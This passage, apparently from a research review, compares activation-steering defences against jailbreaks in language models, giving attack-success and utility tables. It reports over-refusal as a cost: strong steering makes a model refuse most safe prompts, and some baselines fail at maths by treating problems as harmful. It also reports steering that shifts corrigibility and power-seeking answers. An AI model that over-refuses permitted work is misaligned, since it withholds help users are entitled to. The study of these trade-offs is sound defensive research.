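Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, make a shape assumption about harmless activations instead. Their method adds a vector that depends on the activation:

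h′ = h + λΔh

They choose the matrix Δ so that Δh is almost zero for harmless activations and close to a fixed refusal direction r for harmful ones. They find the directions in which harmless activations have almost no component and restrict Δ to act only on those. Within that constraint, they use least squares to fit Δ so that it maps the harmful examples close to r. The method works if harmless activations lie close to a linear subspace and harmful ones extend outside it.

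This requirement is stricter than convexity. If Δ sends two harmful activations h₁ and h₂ to r, then

Δ(th₁ + (1−t)h₂) = tr + (1−t)r = r

for any number t. Every activation on the whole line through h₁ and h₂ gets the same push towards refusal, including those beyond the two ends. Any harmless requests on that line would be refused too. Opposite activations cause a different problem, since they always get opposite pushes. For the clusters at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the best compromise by least squares is Δ = 0, so AlphaSteer would do nothing.

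The method seems better suited to real activations. Sheng and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack on 100 harmful questions each. They also measured utility as the average score on four tests of helpfulness, mathematics and willingness to answer safe questions. In the table, "constant push" means adding the same refusal direction r to every activation.

| Model | Attacks blocked: unmodified | Constant push | AlphaSteer | Utility: unmodified | Constant push | AlphaSteer |
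|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 100% | 92% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 100% | 97% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% | 99% | 98% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

Both methods use the same refusal direction, so the difference in utility comes from making the steering depend on the activation instead of applying it indiscriminately. This comparison does not test the assumed shape. That would require comparing the subspace with another way of selecting activations, such as a curved detector that triggers the same steering.

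The closest baseline adds a refusal vector when an activation is similar enough to known harmful ones. It scored zero on both mathematics tests in all three models, probably because it misclassified the problems as harmful requests. Either a badly placed threshold or a badly chosen region shape could explain that failure.

### Curved boundaries

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, drop the assumption of flat constraints. Their method, BarrierSteer, trains neural networks b₁, …, b_K on activations and counts an activation as safe if every b_k is at least zero. To merge the networks into one score, it computes

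B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁(h)) + … + e^(−κb_K(h)))

which is never above the smallest b_k, so B ≥ 0 implies that every constraint holds. The constant κ controls how closely B follows the smallest score.

The safe region can have any shape, but each correction uses a flat approximation to it. Let h_t be the activation at the current token and h_(t−1) the one before. When B(h_t) is negative, the method replaces the step h_t − h_(t−1) with the closest step u that satisfies

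∇B(h_t)·u + αB(h_t) ≥ 0

where ∇B is the direction in which B rises fastest. The steps that satisfy this condition form a half-space, so the closest one is unique and has an explicit formula. The correction took 2.4 milliseconds per token on Qwen2-1.5B, against 191 for the Safety Polytope's search.

However, the flat approximation does not remove the jump. For the same safe set, |x| ≥ 1, with B = x² − 1 and α = 0.01 (the value in the main tests), an activation of 0.01 at both tokens is moved to about 0.51, and an activation of −0.01 at both is moved to about −0.51. At exactly 0, the slope of B is zero, so no step meets the condition. The corrected activations are still outside the safe set because the method moves towards it gradually over several tokens.

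Tran and colleagues compared the method with the Safety Polytope on harmful requests that were not in the training data. They also ran an adaptive attack, which adapts to the defended model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Nine standard attacks: no defence | Polytope | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no defence | Polytope | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
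| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70 | 67 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72 | 76 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62 | 63 | 25 |

The polytope did much worse on Ministral and Llama2 in Tran and colleagues' tests than in Chen and colleagues' own. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues divided attack prompts between training and testing, while Tran and colleagues held out whole kinds of harmful behaviour.

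Tran and colleagues attribute the gap between the methods to curved boundaries, but the methods also differ in their training loss, distance measure and way of computing a correction. Qwen2's score on a mathematics test fell from 25% to 13% with BarrierSteer, and by about the same amount with the polytope and with activation addition, so the drop seems to have little to do with the shape of the boundary.

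Tran and colleagues isolated the effect of shape better in a smaller experiment. They trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm on Qwen2-1.5B, once with neural networks and once with linear probes, using the same data and merging rule. The unmodified model gave harmful answers 22.77% of the time, compared with 2.89% with linear barriers and 0.86% with neural ones. B is concave when every b_k is linear, so the linear version has a convex safe region in activation space. That convex region prevented about 87% of the harmful answers, and the curved boundaries of the neural version prevented about 96%.

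This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that Qwen2 did not need an encoder. Flat constraints may suit Qwen2 better than Ministral or Llama2, though nobody has reported the same linear test for those two models. Chen and colleagues suggest that flat faces capture harm more easily in Qwen2 because its activations are smaller, with 1,536 numbers instead of 4,096, but this is a guess based on very few models.

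On average, a neural barrier trained on a single category cut the rate of harmful answers across all 14 categories to 4.74%. Either the categories share much of their boundary, or steering away from one kind of harm makes the model more cautious in general.

Another way to use curvature is to bend the path of the correction. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) maps activations to new coordinates that include products and powers of the old ones. It averages each class there, moves the activation along the difference between the averages, and maps the result back approximately.

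In the example with clusters at (±2, 0), x² averages 4 for harmful activations and 0 for harmless ones, so the averages now differ. Lowering x² to 0 moves both harmful clusters to the origin. Raising it from 0 to 4 is ambiguous, because x could become either 2 or −2.

Raval and colleagues tested the method on two small models, using multiple-choice questions about four behaviours, including corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction from people). The table gives the largest rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour.

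| Behaviour | Phi-3.5-mini: curved | Straight | Llama-3.2-1B: curved | Straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 93.4 | 2.1 | 17 | 21 |
| Power-seeking | 14.9 | 2.9 | 47 | 16 |
| Self-awareness | 25.4 | 0.6 | 24 | 14 |
| Wealth-seeking | 6.7 | 2.3 | 28 | 15 |

Results were mixed for the tone of open-ended answers. In Llama, curved steering raised rudeness by 26 points on a 100-point scale, and straight steering raised it by 86. In Phi, curved steering raised it by 100 points and straight steering by 61. None of these tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests.

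Raval and colleagues isolated the effect of curvature only in artificial data, where they placed two classes on separate patches of a sphere and varied its radius. Straight and curved steering did about equally well on nearly flat surfaces, but straight steering pushed points off strongly curved ones. This result concerns the shape of the surface on which the data lie, not the convexity of a class. A flat boundary can separate two patches of a sphere, so a linear probe could classify them perfectly even where straight steering pushes points off the surface.

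Their language-model data also show a milder form of the problem with averages. When they split Llama's activations for uncorrigible answers into clusters, the best direction for each cluster differed considerably from the overall direction, which was a compromise among them but did not vanish.

### Training the model to straighten the boundary

One can try to flatten a curved boundary instead of fitting a method to it. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces COCA, short for "concept concentration", which trains a model on examples that name the harmful concepts in a request and check them before refusing. The aim is to gather information about harm into a linear subspace, where linear edits can act on it.

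Yang and colleagues motivate this with a theorem about edits that make activations statistically independent of the harm label. According to the theorem, any such edit distorts activations more than replacing them all with their average would, unless the edit is constant. As stated, the theorem is false. Suppose harm depends only on whether |x| > 1, and a second coordinate y varies independently of both x and harm. Setting x to its average removes all information about harm and keeps y intact, so it distorts the activations less than setting both coordinates to their averages would. The later version, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, still describes lossless erasure as infeasible in the general nonlinear case. Erasing information about harm does still erase any useful information that is inseparable from it.

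The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Yang and colleagues used ReFT and LoFiT, two methods that learn small linear edits to activations, to train two models on 10,000 harmful and 60,000 helpful instructions. They then measured how often six kinds of attack succeeded. For LoFiT, they also tried SRG, an earlier type of training data that includes reasoning about safety.

| Model and method | Ordinary data | SRG | COCA data |
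|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ReFT | 44.3% | not tested | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoFiT | 44.9% | 17.1% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ReFT | 39.5% | not tested | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoFiT | 40.0% | 18.6% | 16.9% |

Scores in mathematics and programming stayed about the same, and Qwen's refusals of safe prompts fell from 32.8% to 21.2%. But most of the gain also appeared with SRG, so much of it probably comes from teaching the model to reason before it answers. Naming specific concepts seems to help somewhat, since every kind of attack succeeded more often when the researchers replaced them with one generic phrase.

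The only evidence that COCA training changed the shape of the harmful region is a two-dimensional plot of activations, in which harmful and helpful prompts separate more clearly after training. Two groups can overlap in such a plot and still be separable in the full space. A better test would be to train a linear probe and a curved classifier on each model's activations before and after COCA. If COCA flattens the boundary, the gap between the two classifiers' accuracies on held-out prompts should shrink.

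One of the comparison methods, affine concept editing, sets every activation's component along one direction to a fixed value. With this method, attacks on Llama succeeded 9.3% of the time, but the model's average score in mathematics and programming was 7.3, compared with about 44 for the other methods. Projecting every activation onto a hyperplane can damage a model's other abilities in this way when only the harmful activations need to move.

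### Safe activations and safe answers

A correction can put an activation in the region labelled safe without making the answer safe. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the learned barriers capture safety correctly, and that it covers activations, not the generated text. Layers after the correction can also draw on activations at earlier tokens. Lu and colleagues found that capping had a useful effect only when it acted on several layers at once.

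A corrected activation may also be one that no ordinary text produces. Chen and colleagues report that under many attacks their correction made the output incoherent, especially in Ministral. A judge that checks only for harmful content counts nonsense as a successful defence, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that users got sensible replies. Lu and colleagues replayed a conversation in which the unmodified Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions. With capping, Qwen answered with suitable caution and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. This is better evidence of a safe answer than a harm score, but it is only one case.

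The region's label may also cover unwanted answers. *IDEEA* (2026) examines methods that steer models towards truthful answers along one direction. One such method made Llama2-7B's answers more truthful, but 31% of all answers were refusals. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the region labelled truthful includes many unhelpful replies. *IDEEA* instead chooses among several directions based on the input's activation, which avoided most of the unwanted refusals.

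Stronger corrections make the difference between safe activations and good answers plainer. Tran and colleagues varied α, which controls how hard BarrierSteer pushes towards the safe region, in Qwen2-1.5B:

| α | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Safe prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% |
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% |
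| 1.0 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% |

The learned boundary is the same in every row. At the strongest setting, the attack almost never worked, but the model refused more than three-quarters of the safe prompts and lost about a third of its general-knowledge score.
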